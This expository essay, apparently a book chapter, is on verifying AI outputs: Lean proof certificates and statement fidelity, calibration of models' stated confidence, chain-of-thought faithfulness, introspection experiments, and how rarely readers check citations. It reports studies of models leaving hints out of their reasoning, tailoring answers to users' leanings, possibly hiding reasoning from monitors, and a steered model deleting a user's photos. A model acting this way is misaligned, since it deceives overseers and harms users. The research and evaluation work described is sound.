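A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, the user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the theorem follows from the axioms. An accepted proof about all whole numbers covers even those that nobody could test.

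A formal proof is a *certificate*, which is evidence supplied with a claim for a *checker* to test. A checker is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects an artifact. The reader can ignore how the proof was found, even if the search took weeks and used a lot of unreliable code. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, the code that searches for a proof has to produce one that the kernel, Lean's proof checker, can check. A faulty search may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. The value of citations and logs as evidence, by contrast, depends heavily on who produced them.

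A careless reader can still mistake an incomplete Lean proof for a complete one. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of any missing step, even a false one. The editor's check marks appear even when a theorem relies on an earlier result that contains a "sorry", though a simple command reveals the gap by listing the axioms behind the proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, and recommends a stricter tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the theorem statements. Comparator accepts a submission only if its statements and definitions match that file exactly, it uses only permitted axioms, and its proofs pass a kernel check. In the strictest mode, several independently written kernels must accept the proofs. The reader still has to trust Lean's logic and comparator,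 and assume that the kernels don't all share a bug. The reader also has to trust whoever wrote the statements, because Lean can't check whether a statement is the intended one.

### Claim, artifact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues describe this problem for any tool. The tool checks an artifact, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script, rather than the author's claim itself, and reports a verdict such as "proof accepted". A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artifact, but the artifact may not match the claim. *Fidelity* is the match between the claim as stated in words and the artifact that was checked. A check that lacks fidelity is like a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

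They take three examples from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026):

| In the text | In the version for Lean | Why Lean accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| A bound that requires control of m + 4 derivatives of a function | A bound that requires control of m + 5 | The weaker result is also true |
| A number defined as the smallest member of a set, which is empty | The same definition, but Lean uses 0 if the set is empty | The default value makes the number look well defined |
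| "There are infinitely many odd numbers" | "There are infinitely many prime numbers" | Both sentences are true |

Only the example about derivatives comes from a published formalisation. The other two are illustrations.

Eigner and colleagues also had an AI agent check two short claims with the Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. One was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and all three tools confirmed it. The MATLAB code tested only the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6. The explanation of why this covers every n was only in a code comment, which MATLAB did not check.

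The other claim was that the largest value of f(x) = xe^(−x), for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Before running any tool, the agent split the claim into an exact reading, in which the maximum is 37/100, and a rounded reading, in which it lies between 0.365 and 0.375. The Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value 1/e but couldn't prove that it was the maximum, so its results for both readings were inconclusive.

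If the agent had chosen one reading without saying so, it would have reported "proved" or "refuted" depending on the reading, and either verdict would have been correct about the artifact.

Agreement between tools is not evidence that their input represents the original claim accurately, because tools given the same misreading will agree. In this run, the same AI wrote the input for all three tools. The run shows how the method works, but it covered only two claims, too few to show how often the method catches mistakes.

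### A correct theorem with an unchecked argument

A formal proof can establish a theorem without following the author's argument. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². A user who saw the Lean proof compile might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

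A prose proof can be wrong even if Lean accepts an AI's translation of it, because the AI typically revises the translation until Lean accepts it, and those revisions can repair or replace the original argument. Translation can also expose a mistake. The newsletter dlscience reported an attempt to formalise six AI-written proofs. Four of the formalisations compiled, and in one of the other two cases the model appeared to have found an error in the prose proof.

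Bastounis and colleagues take as their main case OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof shows that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time. OpenAI published it both as a prose paper and in Lean. One lemma in the prose paper bounds m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation, using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in Lean needs m + 5, because its proof sums a different series. The two versions also use different formulas for a bound involving pressure and prove it by different methods.

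Neither difference casts doubt on the main theorem, which Lean has verified. Bastounis and colleagues accept this. They argue that the Lean version doesn't show the prose proof to be right, but they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether blow-up can happen may rely on Lean, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's argument.

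An error in the formal statement is more serious, because then Lean hasn't verified the theorem in the text. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking of whether the Lean statements matched the meaning of the text. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a member of the Lean community who looked through them reported that none was accurate. This is one person's judgement of one book, though others made similar complaints.

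### What no algorithm can settle

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every question of fidelity. In their example, a textbook gives an equation with a natural number n and several unknowns. The author takes the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity holds for any number, so the only doubt is whether r exists.

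Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It has a solution for every n (x = n and y = 0), so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. A Lean translation can still compile, because Lean's default value of 0 for an empty set makes r equal to 1.

For polynomial equations with nine or more unknowns besides n, no algorithm can determine in every case whether r exists. Even an algorithm that could tell whether any given program will eventually stop could not do it, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve that problem, known as the halting problem. More elaborate definitions make the question harder, without limit.

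The result rules out a translator that is never wrong and always answers, either with a faithful translation or with "this statement cannot be translated". Bastounis and colleagues summarise it as showing that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a translator that sometimes answers "undecided" could still be right whenever it gives a definite answer. Many mismatches are also easy to find, such as a 5 in place of a 4. A translator could even write the doubtful assumption into the theorem ("if such an n exists, then ..."), which changes the author's claim slightly but in a way the reader can see.

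The result doesn't really support the conclusion Eigner and colleagues draw from it, that a human has to stay involved, because it gives no reason to think that people can settle the cases an algorithm can't. Their example of 0.37 is a better argument. Only the author knows whether 0.37 was meant as an exact value, and computation can't determine this.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Eigner and colleagues propose fixing the wording of each claim before any tool runs, so that nobody can swap it for an easier one. An auditor, who may be an AI, then restates each artifact as a literal sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2 and b = 3 only", and compares that sentence with the claim. This should immediately catch an artifact that has "prime" where the claim has "odd". But restating an artifact is also a translation, and a model that misread the claim could misdescribe the artifact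 in the same way.

The auditor also runs *perturbation tests*, which change one assumption, number or piece of data and repeat the check. If the check still passes when the change should matter, it never used that item. For example, changing 6 to 7 in the claim about n³ − n should make the proof fail, since 7 doesn't divide 2³ − 2. If a translation of the textbook example still compiles with x + y − n = 0, it has not established that r exists. These tests can miss a wrong statement that depends on all its parts.

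Ambiguities go to a person if one reading could be true while another is false. Eigner and colleagues haven't measured how many mismatches the whole procedure finds or how long it takes, and they did not run the audit on their own example.

### The 2026 releases of AI-written mathematics

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results, each with a proof in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that a model generated the arguments and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). It covers problems that, according to OpenAI, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

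A much larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. When a result has no formal proof, readers have to wait for specialists to work through the prose.

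The formal proofs did not establish that the formal statements matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this. The same day, Huxiu's *OpenAI倒了一座“屎山”，数学家正捏着鼻子在里面淘金* (2026) reported that some statements did not match.

For some results, though, comparing the statements takes little work. One of the October papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library. A specialist who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can compare those nine lines with the sentence in the paper and rely on the kernel to check the proof.

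### What it costs to demand a program with each answer

Users could ask for something checkable with every answer, even when the question doesn't require it. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this in *The Price of an Explanation*, using the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash either gave the resulting grid directly or wrote a program that anyone could run on the examples.

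| | Grid only | Program required |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved, best result | 93 | 68 |
| Model calls per puzzle for a score of about 64 | 1.39 | 5.16 |
| Puzzles that the other approach never solved | 28 | 7 |
| Largest saving from stopping early | None | 49% of the permitted calls |

These programs used a restricted set of functions, but ordinary Python did only slightly better at the largest budget. A newer Gemini model solved over 30 more puzzles at every budget when it answered without programs.

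Because the rules allow two attempts, a run that produced programs could stop once it had two that fitted all the examples but gave different answers for the new grid. This saved up to 38% of the permitted calls when the model wrote one program after another, and up to 49% when an automatic search also modified them. Given two programs from the model, that search solved about nine more puzzles without any further calls. Runs that produced only grids could not stop early in this way, because nothing could be checked before scoring.

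Failing the check was strong evidence that a program was wrong. In each set of 120 trials, at most two programs solved the puzzle without fitting all the examples. Passing was much weaker evidence that a program was right. For 106 puzzles, at least one program across all the runs fitted every example, but the best program method solved only 68 puzzles, at most 64% of those cases. Grids chosen by vote from 12 uncheckable answers solved 78% of all the puzzles. On this benchmark, a reader who trusted a program over a voted grid because the program fitted the examples would have been mistaken.

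The examples have the same weakness as the manager's 14 tests, since many different rules fit them and only one is intended.

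## Weighing what a model says about its own confidence, reasoning and states

Claims E ("I am 90% confident" that reminders work) and F ("I gave most weight to the randomised trials") come with no paper, log or proof, but researchers have checked many thousands of self-reports by models. They count how often confident answers are right, plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it, or measure a state inside the model and compare it with the model's description. The results differ so much between kinds of self-report that "uncheckable" is a poor label for all of them. On a simple reading of the proposal, the clinic manager would apply that label to E and F and give them little weight.

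### Confidence in bulk

Testing claim E takes many similar statements. What they test is the model's *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of such statements that turn out true. Suppose someone collects 300 answers from each of two models, 100 at each of three confidence levels, and looks up which are true:

| Stated confidence | Model A: true answers out of 100 | Model B: true answers out of 100 |
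|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61 | 58 |
| 75% | 74 | 61 |
| 90% | 89 | 63 |

Model A is well calibrated, but Model B is right about 60% of the time whatever confidence it states. Bad luck can't explain B's last row. If a calibrated model gave 100 answers at 90% confidence, it would get between 84 and 96 of them right about 97% of the time. Ten answers would be much weaker evidence, because even a calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about one time in 14.

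Calibration alone doesn't help a reader choose what to check. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers also measure the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

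*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requesting a probability with every answer. Some questions had answers that no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%.

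That last result doesn't by itself show bad calibration, because the score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% would score 0.21, which is also worse than the random guesser. Some of the five may have known less than the others. But no calibrated model can expect a score above 0.25, whatever its accuracy, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show bad calibration. It was severely overconfident about physical scenarios and about the exact wording of well-known books.

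A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated along with the answer separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, though the two models made only 17 errors between them. The researchers then kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words, for example as the probability of being wrong. Between 4% and 9% of the answers moved across the 80% confidence mark, so someone checking every answer below 80% would have checked a somewhat different set after each phrasing.

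For claim E, the manager would want counts from medical questions, with the same model version and phrasing. Without them, the manager can reasonably use the 90% to decide which of the model's answers to check first, but it is a poor guide to how often such answers are wrong.

### Asking the model to check itself

In *self-verification*, a model judges whether its own answer is correct. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared these judgements with the probability the model had originally assigned to the answer, which takes less computation to obtain. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, self-verification raised the AUROC of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, and some other models got worse. TinyLlama's AUROC fell from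 0.562 to 0.363, so its self-check usually rated wrong answers above right ones. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.548 or 0.620 on TruthfulQA, depending on the wording of the request.

Phalod's models are small and old by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to newer ones. The difference between the two tests still makes sense, because a model can catch a slip in reasoning on a second look, but if it has absorbed a misconception, it will probably apply it again when it checks.

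Asking the same question several times has a similar weakness. In the trivia study, each model answered every question three more times. DeepSeek repeated the same wrong answer all three times for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight. Like the disciple's agreement in Goldman's example, these repetitions added no evidence.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

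Claim F is about what caused an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. The model produces this text through the same loop as everything else it writes, so the text can leave out something that changed the answer. Even if the randomised trials decided the matter, the chain of thought might not mention them.

Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. One hint in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reads "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint is probably the reason, since nothing else in the question has changed. The researchers then look for any acknowledgement of the hint in the model's written reasoning.

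In this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was only 53.9%. Small differences between models mean little, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

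Users see acknowledgements less often than these figures suggest. By a simple keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same experiments, reports that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of cases, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hints. Either way, a sentence like claim F in the final answer is the least informative evidence of what influenced the model.

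Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, together with material that revealed the user's leanings. Among answers that followed those leanings, they counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to them. For every model, this was 8 to 77 percentage points more common when the material was in the user's message than when a tool returned it. It was also less common for every model when the model had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the user-message and tool conditions by at most seven points.

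The clinic manager could easily create that situation. If an agent read old emails in which the manager was enthusiastic about reminders, the emails might influence its conclusion, and that influence might not appear in its reasoning or its answer.

A model's written reasoning reveals more when the model needs it to do the task. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) hid hints in puzzles, such as long multiplications, that a model had to solve before it could use the hint. Across eleven models, the reasoning tended to show that a model had used a hint, even when the model could have decoded it without writing anything down. None of these models had instructions to conceal anything.

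That last condition may matter more in future. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could control the content of its reasoning substantially better than earlier models. A model that can hide its reasoning does not necessarily do so, and Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of its later behaviour. But outsiders need the raw reasoning to test such statements. *Transparency Disclosures* recommends that developers give it to qualified third parties and publish results from several kinds of test, because no single kind catches every failure. A hint test can catch reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already chosen. To find out whether a model needs its written steps, a tester has to alter them and check whether the answer gets worse.

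### How people explain their own choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a similar experiment on people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought best. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference when the interviewers suggested it.

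Psychologists call this *confabulation*, which means sincerely giving a plausible explanation that doesn't come from any knowledge of the real cause. Young's models did better than the shoppers, but their task was easier because the hint was a sentence in the question, while few people would think of position as a reason to like a pair of stockings.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with the same common-sense theories an observer would use. Such an explanation can be correct by luck, and so could Claim F. Medical reviews usually give most weight to randomised trials and usually mention doing so. A model could therefore write Claim F because reviews contain such sentences, and the claim might also happen to be true of this answer.

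A model's self-report is *accurate* if it matches what the model does or computes, and *grounded* if it is also caused by the state it describes. Accuracy is enough for a user who only wants to know how the model reached one answer, but grounding matters for later answers because an ungrounded report would stay the same if the model's method changed.

### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

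Claim F implies that the answer would have been different if the randomised trials had found no effect. Someone who can rerun the model can test this by reversing the trials' results in the input and leaving everything else unchanged. If the conclusion stays the same, that is evidence against claim F. If it changes, the trials mattered, though perhaps not more than anything else. A thorough test would also reverse the results of the other studies, one at a time.

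*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had each model propose an edit to the input that it predicted would flip its answer. The researchers then made the edit and asked the model again. Larger models predicted their own behaviour better, with the share of edits that worked rising by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour. A second model saw a question and the first model's answer, and predicted how the first model would answer similar questions, first without the first model's explanation and then with it. The explanations generally made the predictions more accurate, so they carried information about the first model's behaviour. The test doesn't show whether the explanations were grounded.

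Researchers with access to a model's internals often don't need its explanation. A model processing text computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and researchers can train a simple statistical model, called a *probe*, to extract particular facts from them. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes could predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes did as well as another language model that had read the complete reasoning.

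### Asking about a planted thought

A model's statement about its present state is harder to test, because normally nobody knows what that state is. Jack Lindsey addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by putting the model in a known state. In *concept injection*, researchers record the pattern of activations that goes with a word such as "poetry", add that pattern to the model's activations while it processes unrelated text, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Because they know what they added, they can check the model's answer.

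In the poetry trial, the model guessed that the thought was about "language itself, or perhaps poetry?" and described it as arriving "like a gentle intrusion or a whisper". The experiment is evidence only for the guess, which can be compared with the concept the researchers injected. Nothing in the experiment could show that the description of how the thought arrived is wrong.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when nothing had been injected. A positive report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence against one. If researchers injected a concept in half of all trials, a trial in which the model reported nothing would still have about a 44% chance of containing an injection.

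Later studies of open models disagree. The most favourable result comes from Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026). In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, they injected a concept at one of ten marked places in a text and asked three models to name the place or answer "none". The models' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten places. Random patterns of the same strength did not produce correct answers. They also found a few parts of each network that affected whether the model reported a change, and others that affected which place it named.

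*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open-weight models could report that someone had altered their computation. Their reports distinguished real alterations from sham trials, where nothing had changed, no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5007). Yet probes on two of the models detected the alteration from the activations with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy, so the information was present but the models' answers did not reflect it. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower when Ferrara had altered something (an AUROC of 0.647).

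The two studies used models of similar size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. Zou and colleagues used the injection strength, layer and 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round, while Ferrara tried several kinds of alteration at many depths. The questions also differed, and one that asks a model to name one of ten places is little affected by a general tendency to answer "yes", which other researchers have found to distort simple detection tests. The LLaMA model that Zou and colleagues used still had trouble with false alarms, and in one setting it answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. Some open models can probably detect some injected patterns under well-chosen conditions, but that gives little reason to believe a model's unprompted remark about an inner state.

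Success also depends on how much help the model gets. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a trial in which two models correctly named "lightning", a word that ranked 18,967th and 25,338th among their candidates without the injection. But the researchers had already written the start of the answer, which stated that the model detected a thought, so the models only had to add the word. Models can also mistake the source of a concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process pictures as well as text often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

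### Reports that come from what they describe

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, comes closest to testing a sentence like claim F, because its models had to state how heavily they weighed different considerations. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights, from −100 to 100, for five attributes such as noise and price. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and the training examples showed only the characters' choices.

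The researchers then inferred the weights the model was using from its choices. In separate conversations, where the model could not see its earlier choices, they asked it to state the weights. They measured agreement between the stated and inferred weights as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Stage of training | Choices against the hidden weights | Stated weights against the choices |
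|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage the model chose well but described its choices badly. By the later stage its descriptions had become accurate, although nobody had trained it to describe anything. Only the largest Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, recovered this ability. Models with four and eight billion parameters learned to choose well, but the weights they stated tended to be the opposite of what their choices implied, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why.

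A network processes text in successive layers, and the accurate version of the model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words could then use those preferences. In a further experiment, which fits this idea, a smaller model that normally described itself badly did much better when training changed only its early layers.

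To find out whether accurate reports were also grounded, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its choices accurately. In each model, they estimated how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the self-reports, then compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

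This is good evidence that the accurate reports drew on much the same machinery as the choices. The measure also works without anyone reading the reports, which could be useful when nobody knows the right answer. But it can't yet settle individual cases, because similarity varied widely among the accurate models (standard deviation 0.26). If their scores follow a bell curve, about one accurate model in six would fall below the average for inaccurate models. Some of those may be what Atkinson and colleagues call correct confabulators, which give the right weights for the wrong reason.

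Choosing a washing machine using five random weights is also much simpler than whatever a model does with many medical papers. The experiment shows that a sentence like F can be grounded, but it doesn't estimate how often such sentences are grounded in ordinary answers.

### Ratings that change with the question, and states that go unreported

Some evaluations ask models to rate their mood on a numerical scale. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with probes for four states (happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness) in eight open models over 800 conversations. As the conversations went on, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell.

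The question itself seems to be part of the problem. Asking for a rating moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive link, the probe reading explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when taken after the question, but only 2.0% when taken before it. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a state, the rating usually moved the same way, so the ratings were not entirely made up. But a rating tracked the probe for its own state better than any other in only 9 of 32 combinations. Martorell and Bianchi point out that reporting an emotion can also change it in people.

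A model can also fail to report a state that strongly affects what it does. Earlier research found a pattern of activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and ordinary sensations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this pattern to three open models during neutral tasks and asked them what, if anything, had changed. A model might infer its condition from the gloomy text it had written, so Ferrara also ran a comparison in which the model received that text without the added pattern.

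Qwen2.5-32B never named the pain in 2,880 trials. For the two smaller models, Ferrara tried 36 combinations of model version, wording and strength. In 35 of them, no report named the pain. In the other, reports named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 when the model saw only the text. But probes told the pain pattern from the sadness pattern at least 98% of the time. The pain pattern also changed behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete the user's photographs or switch on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern and 16% to 29% under the sadness pattern.

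The researchers call the pattern "pain", but that may be the wrong name. When the models completed sentences ending in "I feel:", the pattern produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but none for physical pain. A model that doesn't call this state pain may therefore be right. The self-reports are still unreliable, because Qwen2.5-32B in its original form never reported any change at all. Someone who relied on its reports would have missed a state that put the photographs at risk.

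### The authority people have over their own minds

When a colleague says "I have a headache", nobody asks for evidence. In *First Person Authority* (1984), the philosopher Donald Davidson described a presumption that speakers are right about their own beliefs, hopes and intentions, which does not extend to what they say about other people's. The stocking experiment shows a limit to this authority, because the shoppers were wrong about why they preferred the right-hand pair, even though there was no need to doubt that they preferred it. Ferrara also cites research in which people failed to notice that someone had swapped the option they chose for another. So even a human reviewer's claim to have given most weight to the randomised trials would deserve only moderate trust.

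There is less reason to presume that a report of pain is true when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. Children learn to say "it hurts" when they fall over, in front of adults who can see the scraped knee, and their later reports of pain usually fit with injuries, wincing and a wish for it to stop. A model learned the sentence from the writing of people who had bodies, and could produce it whether or not anything inside the model resembled pain. Developers can also train a model to say "as an AI I do not feel", whether or not that is true. Neither sentence is much evidence about whether the model has feelings.

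| Self-report | What could count against it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| "I am 90% confident" | Far fewer than 90% of many such answers are true | Anyone who can look up the answers |
| "I gave most weight to the trials" | Reversing the trials' results leaves the answer unchanged | Anyone who can rerun the model |
| "I detect a thought about lightning" | The researchers injected something else, or nothing | Someone with access to the activations |
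| "I feel content" | No agreed test | Nobody at present |

The last row differs from the third because a probe can show that a pattern is present and affects behaviour, but not that having the pattern feels like anything. Researchers can use people's reports to learn which brain activity accompanies pain, because they already accept most of those reports. They would need an independent reason to trust a model's reports before using them to learn which patterns, if any, accompany feeling.

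## Deciding how much to check, and what to believe about the rest

The clinic manager could look up every reference, read every log and rerun every test, but for a long answer that might take days. Most readers instead check almost nothing.

### What readers do by default

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web pages that a search had found for that answer, while for others they were random pages taken from other people's questions. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five.

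Relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust ratings after adjustment for participants' backgrounds, and random ones added about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, though less than relevant ones do. The effect of random citations could be chance, because the margin of error for groups of this size is at least 0.2 points.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over it to see the web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Answers whose random citations they checked had an average rating of 7.55, no higher than answers without citations. Checking may not have caused the low ratings, since people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check. Seeing a random citation did not noticeably lower participants' trust in later answers.

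Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. Reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The results of the two experiments may differ because a link taken from someone else's question looks wrong at a glance, while an invented link can look right until somebody opens it.

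Sources can also protect readers from errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, 78.2% of participants agreed with it. Adding three links lowered that agreement to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%.

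These links led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information, which explains much of the difference from the other experiments. Kim and colleagues also measured whether people answered correctly, not just how much they trusted the model's answer. Even here, links made people more confident in their final answers when the model was wrong. So a link can make any answer look better, but it corrects an error only if the page has the right information and someone reads it.

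When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people chose to click. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

People seem to check even less outside experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, though the count covered only the first three sources. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that, between October 2024 and July 2025, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Some of the ChatGPT sessions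 involved no web search, so there may have been no source to open.

Google's AI Overviews seem to discourage people from visiting other sites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Many of these searches were probably too trivial to need checking, but readers who bring the same habits to a medical or financial question are relying on the mere presence of a citation.

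### Which claims to check first

A check is most useful when a claim is likely to be false, would do a lot of harm if it were, and takes little time to test. As a rough formula:

value of a check per minute = chance the claim is false × harm if it is false × chance the check reveals the error ÷ minutes needed

Suppose the clinic is deciding whether to pay for a reminder service. The manager makes some rough guesses, and assumes that each check would reveal any error:

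| Claim | Chance it is false | Harm if false | Minutes to check | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial reports a 12% fall | 10% | $3,000 | 5 | $60 |
| The clinic may text patients without asking for consent | 10% | $20,000 | 40 | $50 |
| Reminders caused the fall | 30% | $6,000 | 60 | $30 |
| The trial began in March 2019 | 10% | $5 | 5 | $0.10 |

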